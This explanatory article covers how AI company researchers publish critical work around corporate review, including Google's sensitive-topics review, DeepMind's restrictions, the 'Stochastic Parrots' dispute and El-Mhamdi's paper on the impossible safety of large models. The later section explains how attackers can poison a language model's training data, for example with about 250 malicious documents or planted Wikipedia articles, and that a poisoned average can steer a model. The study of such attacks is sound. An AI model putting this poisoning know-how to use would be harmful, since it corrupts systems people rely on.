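# How AI company researchers publish critical work outside company channels

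## How research leaves an AI company, and the routes around company review

Companies now do much of the most advanced research on artificial intelligence, and their researchers usually need permission to publish it. In an internal process called publication review, the company approves, changes, delays or refuses a paper before its authors submit it to a journal or conference or post it online. Some of the papers that meet objections are critical research, meaning their findings count against the company's products, claims or plans, or against the technology it sells. If the company refuses such a paper, or sets conditions the authors reject, the work may still come out another way. A university coauthor may submit it, an employee may post it on a forum, someone may publish it anonymously, or the researcher may resign and publish it afterwards. Some researchers take one of these routes without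 asking first because they expect the company to refuse.

*Publish or profit* (Hemmadi, 2024) recounts how American technology firms hired many university computer scientists into their own laboratories in the mid-2010s and let them go on publishing. In 2017, Google researchers published the best-known result of that period, a paper on the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. OpenAI used the transformer to build the models behind ChatGPT, whose launch in November 2022 showed how much money a company could make by selling models instead of publishing research about them. By February 2024, leading firms were telling staff to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing altogether, according to Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*. Academics could not easily fill the gap because few universities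 can pay for the computing power that the largest models need, so only company staff are equipped to answer some questions about those models.

### What reviewers look for

Companies have sound reasons to review their researchers' papers before publication. A paper can reveal a trade secret, and that can't be undone. ServiceNow, a business-software firm with an AI research group centred in Montreal, told Hemmadi that it is less likely to publish on technology it is building into products. When it does publish, it replaces its proprietary datasets with public ones, and it sometimes files for intellectual property protection first. Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models, withholds training data and some performance improvements, for safety as well as business reasons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Albergotti that it remained committed to publishing all of its safety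 research but held back findings on capabilities.

Security is another reason for a company to delay publication. A paper that explains how to break a system helps attackers until someone fixes the system, so security researchers usually warn the maker before publishing. Companies also have reason to check a paper's quality, because readers trust it partly because of the company's name. In February 2021, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, told staff that he wanted ethical AI research but objected to environmental figures "off by close to a factor of a hundred". He was complaining about a paper by Timnit Gebru, who stood by her citation.

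Protecting the company's reputation is much harder to defend as a reason for refusing publication, and harder to detect. A reviewer might ask for citations to work on fixing a problem because the paper seems one-sided or because the reviewer wants the product to look better, and the comment could be the same in either case. Company reviewers have a stake in the outcome even when their comments are right. Peer review, in which independent specialists assess a paper for a journal or conference, reduces this ambiguity because those reviewers are not selling the product.

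### A paper's path through Google

Outsiders know Google's review process unusually well because staff have leaked so much about it. Dean described the standard review in a December 2020 email to employees, published in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. A "cross functional team", drawn from more than one part of the company, reviews every paper bound for an outside venue, and Google requires two weeks for this. The team may clear the paper, ask for changes, or find it unsuitable for submission. Authors often start collecting comments well before the review. Gebru wrote that she had sent her draft to more than 30 researchers, and had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before writing it. Dean was defending Google's refusal of her paper, so his email is one party's account, but it fits what eight current and former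 employees told Reuters about a standard check for pitfalls such as disclosing trade secrets.

In 2020 Google added a "sensitive topics" review on top of that check. Reuters revealed it that December in a story that Insurance Journal ran as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020). Three employees said the review began in June. It required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis, sentiment analysis, and the sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation. Google's internal list had dozens of entries, including China, Israel, the oil industry, COVID-19, religion, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend web content, and bias in Google's own services. The company explained on an internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" could raise ethical, reputational,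 regulatory or legal issues.

This policy went beyond protecting secrets in two ways. Google openly named reputation as a concern and put its own services on the list. The consultation also came before the research, so an objection could end a project before a paper was written.

Reuters found three papers that Google's reviewers had pressed authors to soften. The evidence is strongest for a study of recommendation systems, the software that chooses what a YouTube user sees next. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. Reuters saw a draft containing "concerns" that such systems can promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. In the published text, which no longer mentioned Google products, the authors wrote that the systems can promote "accurate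 information, fairness, and diversity of content". The new wording nearly reverses the finding, and a reader of the final paper could not know about the change. Reuters had only one source for a paper on understanding foreign languages, who said that the authors had agreed to reviewers' request to tone down a remark about Google Translate's mistakes.

The remaining case concerned *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, which showed that a language model can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The review took more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers, and the authors removed passages on copyright and European privacy law. One of them, Nicholas Carlini, later emailed hundreds of colleagues about what the company's lawyers had required. Reuters obtained the email, and BusinessLIVE published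 the Reuters story as *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). The lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had struck out mentions of Google technology. Google answered that it did not object to the topic and had corrected legal terms that the authors used inaccurately. This explanation is plausible for "breach", another word the lawyers removed, which has a legal meaning. It is less convincing for "concerns", and it does not explain the removal of references to Google technology.

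Reuters could document only three papers, a small number beside the more than 1,000 projects that Dean counted for the year, over 200 of them papers on developing AI responsibly. There may have been others, but Google plainly allowed a good deal of research on AI's harms to be published. The executives conceded part of the complaint. At a staff meeting in February 2021, Dean said the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing" and assigned Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify its rules. Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, promised a questionnaire by the end of June to assess each project's risk, and said that most papers would need no extra vetting.

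### Stricter vetting at DeepMind

Competition gave Google a different motive for holding papers back. According to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, the company decided to limit its sharing of AI research until it had built the findings into products. In 2023 it also merged Google Brain into DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014.

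In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made its own research much harder to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to the newspaper, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Márquez writes in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that generative AI work managers judged "strategic" now faced a six-month embargo, while ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* gives six months as the upper limit. Managers stopped other papers entirely. One current researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general ..."

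Much of the alarm outside the company concerned inventions. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI firm Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, so readily. An embargo on inventions is a familiar commercial choice, though, and many companies have never published theirs. The scientists' other claims bear more directly on critical research. They said that DeepMind also held back comparisons in which Google's Gemini models did badly, and that it had blocked work on weaknesses in a competitor's systems. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* names the competitor as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to ITdaily's summary, DeepMind blocked the work because it did not want to appear "hostile". Concern for users would justify waiting until OpenAI had repaired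 the flaws, but a worry about seeming hostile would remain after the repair.

DeepMind replied that it still shares a great deal of research with the academic world but acknowledged that its policy had changed, so the tighter rules are not in dispute. The claims about how often managers used them against unflattering results come from scientists whom the newspaper did not name. Some of them had left the company, and one called a ban on publishing a "career killer".

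Google reorganised DeepMind again in August 2026. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder, stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations from California, reporting directly to Google's chief executive. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that engineers feared the laboratory would lose its independence, while a Google spokesperson said it would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Nolan reports no change to the review of papers. Google also moved its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs department, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. The move changes whom the team reports to and may eventually affect what it publishes, but it is not itself a new rule about papers.

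### Refused, altered, delayed, never submitted

People who complain that a company "suppressed" a paper may mean one of four things. The company may have refused it, as DeepMind's scientists say happened to some of their papers. It may have altered the paper, as Google's reviewers did with the recommendation study, so that the public reads a different version from the one the authors first wrote. It may have delayed publication, as under the six-month embargo. Or the authors may never have submitted the paper, because they guessed the outcome or an early consultation discouraged them.

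The evidence that review affected a paper depends on what happened to it. A refusal usually leaves a message and an aggrieved author. An alteration leaves drafts, which outsiders see only if somebody leaks them. A delay is easy to prove but hard to interpret, since the company can truthfully say it published the paper, but in a field that moves this fast, six months may be enough to make a result useless. Work that nobody submitted leaves almost no trace, so the small number of known refusals doesn't prove that review has little effect. Nor can every unwritten paper be blamed on review, because researchers drop projects for many reasons.

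The situations also overlap. If a company will release a paper only with changes that its author rejects, the company has in effect refused to release it. Here, "withheld research" covers both this case and outright refusal.

### The routes and the contracts

Three kinds of contract terms still apply to a researcher who bypasses company review. A confidentiality agreement forbids staff to disclose company information, usually even after they leave. Ownership terms commonly give the employer whatever staff produce as part of their job, which can include code, data and drafts. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even if it reveals nothing confidential.

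An outside coauthor, typically at a university, has signed none of these agreements with the company and can submit a joint paper without its approval. The employee is still bound by them, so she may have to remove her name or her affiliation (the institution printed beside an author's name) from the paper. She also cannot lawfully give her coauthor internal data that the company has not cleared.

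Current staff can also post work themselves, on a personal page or on a site such as the Alignment Forum, a moderated website for technical discussion of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some employers allow this, and a post can go up faster than a conference paper. The author is still bound by every term of their employment contract and depends on the employer's goodwill. Opinion is safer to post than results. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, shared only an opinion when he publicly dismissed the restrictions in Google's 2026 Pentagon contract as "meaningless weasel words".

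Publishing anonymously does not change these obligations. An employee who posts company secrets under a pseudonym breaks the same agreement as one who signs the post, and the only benefit is that the employer is less likely to find out. Anonymity also prevents readers from checking whether the writer ever worked at the company they claim.

After researchers leave, the company can no longer review their papers, but the confidentiality agreement still applies and the company still owns their past work, so former staff often start again from public data. A non-disparagement clause can also outlast the job. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) describes British DeepMind contracts with a lifetime ban on criticism. Whistleblower law overrides such terms for some disclosures in the public interest, but it does not protect criticism in general.

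### Six things a route can cost

Judging what is lost by taking a route around company review requires comparing the work that came out with what review would have released, which might have been a softened paper, a late paper or nothing. Six kinds of loss are worth tracking.

- Access to data: authors outside the company's systems may lose the internal models, records and computing power that made the study possible, or be unable to show readers what they saw.
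- Outside checking: a post can reach thousands of people without any specialist having examined it. Replication, an attempt by other researchers to reproduce the result, is difficult if the data stay with the company.
- Named authorship: readers lose a way to judge the source, and the author loses the credit on which a research career depends.
- Completeness: authors may cut product names, figures or whole findings to stay within a contract, much as Google's lawyers cut them for other reasons.
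- Timeliness: a warning about a product helps less once the product has shipped, and resigning or recruiting a coauthor takes months.
- Readership: a preprint, meaning a paper posted publicly before or without peer review, may reach specialists but not regulators. A leak may reach everyone, most of whom will remember the quarrel with the company better than the finding.

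## The "Stochastic Parrots" paper: university coauthors and a pseudonym

"Stochastic Parrots", a critique of large language models written in 2020, had seven authors, five at Google and two at the University of Washington. After they submitted it to a conference, Google told its employees to withdraw the paper or remove their names. It was published in early 2021 under the names of the two university authors and one researcher who had since left Google, plus a pseudonym.

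### What the authors argued

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. They defined a language model as a system trained to predict a piece of text, such as a word, from the text around it. They measured its size by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and the amount of training text. Both were growing fast. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters in 2019 and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. Two years later, Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion parameters and was trained on 745 gigabytes.

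"Stochastic Parrots" contains no experiments. In the slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, described it as a survey and position paper with no new data analysis (Bender, 2022). Its argument therefore depends on other people's studies and on how well it combines them.

"Stochastic Parrots" begins with energy use, citing an estimate by Emma Strubell and two colleagues that developing one model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person accounts for about five tonnes a year. Bender and her coauthors were most troubled by who would bear the environmental harm. They wrote that the Maldives may be largely under water by 2100, yet nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

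Their next concern was training text that nobody had examined. Web text is plentiful but far from representative. OpenAI built the training set for its GPT-2 model from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey two thirds of Reddit's American users were men. Filtering the text can make it even less representative. The makers of another large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 banned words, most of them sexual, which excluded pornography but also pages written by and for gay and transgender people. "Stochastic Parrots" calls for developers to budget for documentation from the start and to collect no more text than they can document.

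They also warned that people mistake fluent text for understanding. A model trained only on text learns which words tend to go together, they argued, but has no access to what the words mean. Readers supply the meaning themselves, as they do with anything written in a language they know. They used the term "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together by probability "without any reference to meaning". Mistaking fluency for understanding can cause harm. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them", and the smoother a translation reads, the less reason a reader has to suspect an error. Researchers could also fool themselves, because some models had scored well on tests of language understanding by exploiting accidental clues in the questions.

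### From approval to an order to withdraw

The project began in September 2020 with a Twitter message to Bender from Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. According to Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Gebru asked whether Bender had written anything on the ethics of the new language models. Bender had not, and the two decided to write a paper together. Bender brought in Angelina McMillan-Major, a doctoral student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three other Google researchers, Ben Hutchinson, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran. They had to finish by 7 October, the deadline for FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. According to Bender's slides, the paper cleared "pub-approve", Google's internal approval step, before submission.

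Senior people at Google knew about the project. Gebru mentioned it to Jeff Dean in October, and he replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it". Marian Croak, an engineering executive who sat on an internal review panel, asked for a copy. In late November, Megan Kacholia, an executive, summoned Gebru to a video meeting at short notice and gave her until the 27th, the day after Thanksgiving, to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names.

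Gebru never received the objections in writing. Kacholia sent a document to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, and told him to read it to her without handing it over. By Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, the objections were that the authors treated their topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems they described. The document suggested no specific edits. Gebru answered with six pages defending the paper and asking how the authors might revise it.

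On 1 December Gebru told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future work. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her team could cope. The same day she wrote to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nothing came of them. Kacholia rejected these terms the next evening. She wrote that Gebru's employment should end sooner than Gebru had proposed, and that parts of the email to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

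Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. VentureBeat reported her statement that she had never offered to resign, which is hard to reconcile with the deal as Simonite describes it. But "fired" seems the better word, because she had offered to leave at a later date and Google ended her job at once, citing her conduct as a reason. Simonite's account is the fullest, though a writer on Language Log, a blog run by linguists, thought it came mainly from Gebru's and Mitchell's side.

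### Dean's account and Bender's

According to Fortune (2020), Gebru and Google agreed that the company had asked her to withdraw a paper she had already submitted. They disagree about whether the paper deserved to be withdrawn.

In the email to staff that Platformer published, Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks, and had then submitted it without waiting for reviewers' comments. Bender wrote in her slides that it had cleared internal approval and gone to more than 30 readers. The two accounts agree on the approval, since Dean conceded that the paper "was approved for submission". They differ on whether an approval given within a day counts as a review. The readers' comments don't settle this, because Bender places them alongside the conference's own peer review, after the deadline.

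There was still plenty of time to change the paper when Kacholia called her meeting. Google had had about six weeks to read it by then, and FAccT did not need a final text until 22 January. Dean may well be right that the paper came late, but that explains little of what Google did next.

His other complaint was that the paper "ignored too much relevant research" on making large models more efficient and reducing their bias. The draft had 128 references, and MIT Technology Review found in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* that it did mention efforts to shrink models and to measure bias. Bender told the magazine she was open to adding more. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". He was describing only his own experience, but authors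 routinely add missing citations in revision, and Gebru had asked for the chance to revise. Google later said that managers had held back their feedback because they feared she would spread it around the company, which might explain the secrecy but not the demand for a retraction.

### Who signed, and who could not

Google's ultimatum allowed the paper to appear without its employees' names, and in practice the company could not have insisted on more. Bender and McMillan-Major did not work for Google and did not need its permission to publish. Bender also had tenure, and told MIT Technology Review that the episode showed the value of academic freedom. Because the paper was a survey, the university authors could finish it without Google's data, code or computing power, and without revealing the company's secrets. FAccT's main reviewers had completed their work before the story reached the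 press, so they judged the paper without knowing who wrote it. The conference accepted it on 22 December.

The published version lists four authors. Bender and McMillan-Major are listed with their university. Gebru no longer worked for Google and could sign as a member of Black in AI, a group she had cofounded. The last author is listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", with a Gmail address under the same name.

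Shmitchell is Margaret Mitchell. Google had suspended her on 20 January, two days before the final text was due, but she was still an employee. Through a lawyer, she told Reuters that her name had come off because of a company order, as Dastin and Dave (2021) report in *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*. The affiliation seems to be a private joke about Gebru's six-page reply, which Gebru had titled "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google" because she did not know who had written the objections. Anyone who followed the field would have recognized Mitchell, so the pseudonym did not protect her, but it let her comply with the order while making the order visible. Google fired her on 19 February for what it called violations of its conduct and security policies, including moving confidential documents out of the company.

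Hutchinson, Díaz and Prabhakaran are missing from the author list. On the last page, the remaining authors explain that the paper is the work of seven people, but "some were required by their employer to remove their names". They do not name the employer. A few lines later, the three men appear in a long list of people thanked for comments and discussion, which does not distinguish them from colleagues who had only read a draft.

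The three removed names were public, since VentureBeat had printed them in December, around the time that Bender was asking MIT Technology Review to leave them out for fear of repercussions. But the three lost formal credit, because citations that follow the printed author list omit them. Bender has tried to make up for this in her talks by naming all seven authors and pointing to the earlier research that the three contributed, including Díaz's work on age bias and a study by Hutchinson and Prabhakaran of how language models treat disability. Two years after publication, the AI research institute DAIR held *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023), where the "listed co-authors" were still the ones who looked back on the paper.

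### Whether the final text met Dean's objections

The authors kept revising until at least 21 January, and the reference list grew from 128 entries to 158. They also toned down some sentences. In the draft they used "inherently risky" to describe a method that relies on datasets too large to document, but in the final text they warn of "documentation debt" instead.

"Stochastic Parrots" only partly meets Dean's objection about bias. It covers finding bias and choosing better training text in much more detail than techniques for reducing bias in an existing model. It also gives a reason to doubt that technical checks could ever be enough. A tester has to know in advance which social groups a model might treat badly, and those groups differ from one culture to another. Dean could have disputed that argument, but the paper's limited coverage of those techniques was more than an oversight.

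Dean had the better case on energy, and *Stochastic Parrots* kept the disputed figure of 284 tonnes. The figure is an estimate of emissions from a neural architecture search, in which a computer tries thousands of model designs to find a good one. Google had run the search, and Strubell's team, working from outside, had projected what it would have emitted on standard graphics chips in an average American data centre. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) showed that the projection was far too high. The real search had processed its training text in batches an eighth of the size that Strubell's team assumed, and had dropped more than 13,000 of its 15,000 candidate models early. *Primer* (2021), a later paper on architecture search, gives the corrected estimate as 3.2 tonnes. The original figure is 89 times as large, which must be the "factor of a hundred"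 in Dean's complaint to staff.

Bender and colleagues also wrote, incorrectly, that Strubell's team had trained the model, when it had only made a projection for somebody else's search. Dastin and Dave reported that Gebru responded to Dean by saying that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the same study. That is a fair defence of relying on the study, but it doesn't show that the number was right.

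Still, Patterson and colleagues posted their correction in April 2021, a month after the conference, so "Stochastic Parrots" could not have cited it. Google had run the search itself and was best placed to supply the true figure. If a reviewer had sent Gebru a note about it in October, the paper would have been better, and its argument about who bears the environmental harm would still have held with a smaller number.

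### Goldberg's criticism

The most useful criticism of the paper's content came from outside Google. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language, posted *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (Goldberg, 2021) on 23 January 2021, as soon as the final text was available. He endorsed most of the paper and thought it much improved since the draft he had read. His main objection was that the authors blamed size for faults that any language model can have. A small model can also waste energy, pick up racist language from bad data and be impossible to interpret. Switch-C, the largest model they listed, was more efficient than some smaller ones. Goldberg worried that readers would conclude that small models were safe.

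Gebru replied on social media that the authors counted training data as part of a model's size, and their introduction does define size that way. Goldberg answered that they had then shown only that a large dataset may lack variety or quality, and had given no reason to think a dataset could be too large. He seems to have missed part of their argument. They proposed limiting datasets to the amount of text that developers can document, and they cited evidence that larger models are easier to prompt into revealing personal information from their training text. His objection does hold for bias, because nothing in the paper shows that a smaller model trained on the same text would be less prejudiced.

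Goldberg also accused the paper of taking a political position without admitting it. He read its section on harms as a demand that language models never produce slurs or stereotypes. He replied that a model of language might reasonably reflect how people actually talk, and that a model that had never seen a slur could not recognise one in an abusive message. Two readers objected in comments on his post that the paper had only described what could go wrong if someone published such output. One of them, signing as Mark, added that text scraped from the web is not a faithful sample of how people use language. The next day, Goldberg added a note accepting that the section could be read in this milder way. His view was closer to the paper's than he thought, because "Stochastic Parrots" also objected to filtering out every page containing a slur, on the grounds that this removes text in which minorities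 reclaim the word.

The exchange took two days and left both sides clearer about what they disagreed on. Unlike Google's reviewers, Goldberg signed his objections and put them where the authors could answer them.

### An audience for the quarrel

Mitchell had expected the paper to seem boring. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* called it "so bland and uncontroversial" that Google's reaction was hard to understand. Without the dispute, its readers would probably have been language researchers and people who study the ethics of AI. But Bender's *Stochastic Parrots* page lists more than 30 news stories and other pieces about it in eight languages, as well as translations into French and German. One entry, a Bloomberg story from April 2022, reports that a Google paper had cited the research.

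Much of that attention went to the quarrel. The headlines of the first three stories on Bender's list are about Gebru's departure from Google, and Bender told the audience at her talk that they had probably heard of the paper in the news before reading it. Many people also read an early draft that the authors did not want circulated, after someone leaked the version that had gone through Google's approval to Reddit. By 11 January, before the authors had finished revising the paper, Michael Lissack (2021) had posted *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots*, an article attacking the paper's ethics and its use of evidence.

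The title has since become better known than the argument. People often quote Bender as saying that AI is a stochastic parrot. In a later post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, she denied ever saying this and explained that the phrase describes large language models when people use them to generate text. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes debaters for using the phrase to make several different claims without saying which they mean, and for continuing to use it after others have refuted the claim at issue.

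### What Google changed

Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed an open letter supporting Gebru, and FAccT's organisers dropped the company as a sponsor. On 19 February 2021, the day Google fired Mitchell, its research executives promised clearer rules and a questionnaire at a staff meeting. They also announced an outside audit of racial equity in the AI organisation, and Ghahramani told staff that they needed to be comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research. Croak took over ten teams working on subjects such as racial bias in algorithms. In a message that Bloomberg obtained and NDTV reported, Dean apologised for how he had handled Gebru's exit. Google said it would start grading executives on diversity goals.

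Most of this concerned how Google treats its staff. The most important change for critical papers was firmer guidance on the company's "research goals and priorities". A Google source told Simonite this meant that future projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other in-house experts. An author writing about the faults of a Google product would therefore have to satisfy more people with an interest in selling it. Gebru had asked Google who had reviewed her paper and exactly what they had said. Neither Simonite nor Dastin and Dave mention any promise to tell future authors either of those things.

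## Two Google security researchers: removing the company's name and pushing papers through

El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi worked at a university himself, so he did not need to recruit a university coauthor. Polytechnique Insights' *El Mahdi El Mhamdi* lists him as an assistant professor at École Polytechnique, a French engineering school, and a research scientist at Google. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, which he worked on while at Google, came out without the company's name. Nicholas Carlini, whose email about Google's lawyers had reached Reuters in 2021, stayed at the company until March 2025 and kept its name on his work. When he left, he wrote that he had managed to publish only by pushing his papers through.

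### Memorising what strangers write

El-Mhamdi and his coauthors surveyed existing theorems instead of attacking a particular product. They concluded that nobody is likely to build a large model that has both high accuracy and strong security guarantees. They were concerned that a model may leak private information from its training text, and that an attacker may "poison" a model by planting text in the training data to change its behavior.

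They began by arguing that high accuracy seems to require a model to memorise large amounts of training data. As evidence, they cited Carlini's paper on extracting training data from language models, which Google's lawyers had softened. Much of what a model memorises comes from ordinary users, who write about private matters, and some comes from fake accounts.

Users also differ greatly in how they write, and each supplies too little text to give a reliable picture even of their own habits. The paper quantifies this second problem. Suppose each piece of a user's text yields a list of d numbers, one for each model parameter, showing which way that text would push the parameter during training. If each number has a standard deviation of σ across pieces of text, averaging m pieces leaves a typical error of σ/√m in each number. Squaring the d errors, adding them and taking the square root gives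 σ√(d/m), the typical distance between the user's average and the average that unlimited text would give.

If σ = 1, the model has a billion parameters and a user supplies 10,000 pieces of text, the error in each number is only 0.01, but the total distance is √(1,000,000,000/10,000), or about 316. The user would have to supply a billion pieces of text to bring that distance down to 1. An honest person's data can therefore look very unusual even by that person's own standards, which makes it hard to spot a malicious contributor by looking for unusual data.

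The figure of 316 describes one user's sample before a developer combines it with anyone else's, and is not an error rate for any deployed model. It assumes that all billion numbers vary independently and by the same amount. If only 1,000 of them varied, the distance would be about 0.3. Real training data may well have some such structure, but the formula doesn't measure how much. The authors thought language was likely to be worse than their simple case in another way, because most sentences are rare and a small sample of them is seldom representative.

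### From averages to language models

A model learns in small steps, and at each step the training program averages the changes to the parameters that different users' data would produce. An attacker who can distort that average can steer the model.

The paper supported the connection in two ways. First, it cited a proof that planting bad data and sending the training program false directions are roughly equivalent attacks. The proof covers linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than language models, and the paper acknowledged that the setting was restricted. Second, it noted that averaging is itself a simple learning problem, so a method for securing every kind of learning would also secure averages. If securing averages is impossible, no such method can exist.

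That reasoning is sound, but it leaves a gap. A developer only needs to secure the training of a language model, not every kind of learning, and the hard cases for averaging might not arise there. The authors conceded in a footnote that particular models may escape the result, but they saw no clear reason why transformers would be an exception. This argument is about who bears the burden of proof, and much of the dispute over the word "impossible" depends on whether a reader accepts it.

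A small example shows why nobody can fully secure an average. Ten users each report a number between −1 and +1, and one of them is malicious. Nine report −1 and one reports +1. If the attacker reported +1, the honest users' average is −1. But the attacker could be one of the nine, in which case the honest users' average is about −0.78, from eight reports of −1 and one of +1. The reports are identical in both cases, so any method must produce the same estimate for both, and that estimate will be wrong by at least 0.11 in one of them.

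If f of N users are malicious and reports can be up to a distance Δ from zero, no method can guarantee an error smaller than fΔ/(N − f). The authors applied this to a model with a trillion parameters and one malicious user in every thousand. They expected Δ to grow with the square root of the number of parameters, which makes it about a million here. The unavoidable error is then about 1,000, which they reported as its square, about a million.

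The figure of a million is less alarming than it sounds, because an error of 1,000 is a thousandth of Δ. Attackers who make up a thousandth of the users can therefore shift the average by a thousandth of the possible range. The paper makes a better point about the end of training, when honest users' pushes nearly cancel out and their true average is close to zero. Individual pushes can still be very large, so even a small share of attackers may outweigh that average. The theorem does not settle whether they could use this to make a model do something specific.

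According to the paper, known methods can keep training secure if most users are honest and each can supply unlimited data from the same source. Its pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on how much people's writing differs. The paper gave general reasons for thinking the differences are enormous but did not measure them in a real training set.

### The limits of privacy guarantees

The paper's privacy argument used a standard called differential privacy, under which training must produce almost the same model whether or not any one person's data is included. Developers usually meet this standard by adding random noise, which reduces accuracy. Under a bound the authors adapted, the privacy requirement can force the squared error in an average up to roughly d²/N², where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of users, ignoring smaller terms and the strength of the guarantee.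 An accurate result would therefore need many more users than parameters. A model with a trillion parameters could never have enough users, since there are only about eight billion people.

They used this result to challenge claims that researchers had already built private language models. One such model had 1.35 million parameters and was trained on data from 763,430 users, a very different ratio of parameters to users from that of a modern system. Other researchers had protected each piece of text instead of each person. In differential privacy, a number called ε limits how much the protected item can change the odds of any outcome, and an ε of 3 allows a factor of about 20. But if a person mentions the same secret in five messages, the simplest calculation multiplies the five factors and allows a factor of more than three million. The authors noted that a more careful calculation gives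 a lower limit, but the protection still weakens quickly.

They then argued that even the strict standard falls short, because removing one person's own text does not remove what others have written about them. Parents discuss their children in emails, for example, and relatives share genes and illnesses. This objection doesn't depend on the parameter count or the theorems, and it is perhaps the easiest part of the paper to apply to a real product.

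Later experiments have strengthened the warning about poisoning. The Independent reported on a preprint in which researchers needed only about 250 malicious documents to poison a language model, whatever the size of the model or its training set. Two of them, Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks of the Alan Turing Institute, wrote that an attacker could fairly easily create that many poisoned Wikipedia articles. In El-Mhamdi's theorem, the damage depends on the attackers' share of all users. The experiment does not confirm this, because the attack still worked when 250 documents were a smaller share of a larger training set. Poisoning was therefore easier in practice than the theorem alone might suggest, for reasons it does not cover.

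### A paper about Google's products

Much of this mathematics would have caused little concern in a specialist journal, but the authors also applied it to named products, several of them Google's. They described how Google researchers had trained software on what people typed into their phone keyboards, and warned that such systems could memorise messages that users believed to be encrypted. They also discussed YouTube, where a search for "climate change" returned scientific videos while one for "climate manipulation" returned many unscientific ones. Google's list of sensitive topics included both recommendation systems and bias in its own services.

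In the conclusion, the authors wrote even more bluntly that large models were "bound to be dangerous" and called for a moratorium on developing, deploying and selling them. They also compared technology companies' influence over research with disinformation campaigns by the tobacco, sugar and oil industries, citing the Google manager's instruction to "strike a positive tone". In a footnote to that passage, they added that "this very paper has long been stalled by Google's approval system" because of one author's second affiliation.

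A fair reviewer could have asked for changes, because the theorems concern worst-case guarantees, while "bound to be dangerous" is a claim about what will happen. But Google could not easily have repeated Jeff Dean's complaint that "Stochastic Parrots" ignored work on fixing the problems. El-Mhamdi and his coauthors gave a whole section to proposed remedies, which they called "alchemical fixes" because they came without guarantees. They argued that testers cannot try every possible question and that repairs may not last. For example, developers had dealt with gender bias in translations from Turkish in 2018, but the same fault turned up with Hungarian in 2021.

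The footnote is direct testimony that Google delayed the paper, though it does not describe the reviewers' objections. *Google Bard is a glorious reinvention of black-hat SEO spam and keyword-stuffing*, a short blog post, quotes a commentator who makes a stronger accusation. The commentator says that Google "tried to censor" the paper, that this eventually led El-Mhamdi to leave, and that the authors then updated the text to say what they had wanted to say all along. If so, Google's review changed an earlier version as well as delaying it. The quoted passage offers no evidence for this and includes nothing from Google, so it is much weaker support than the authors' own footnote.

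### Publishing as a professor

A researcher with a second post can list that institution under his name instead. This also lets the company avoid appearing to endorse a paper it dislikes, which may suit both sides. But unlike Emily Bender, El-Mhamdi was still bound by a Google contract, whatever affiliation his paper listed. As the footnote shows, one author's link to Google was enough to hold up the whole group's work.

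El-Mhamdi gave up little by publishing as an academic, because proving or collecting theorems takes no company data or large computers. Someone who had found a flaw by studying Google's internal records could not have moved the work to a university in the same way.

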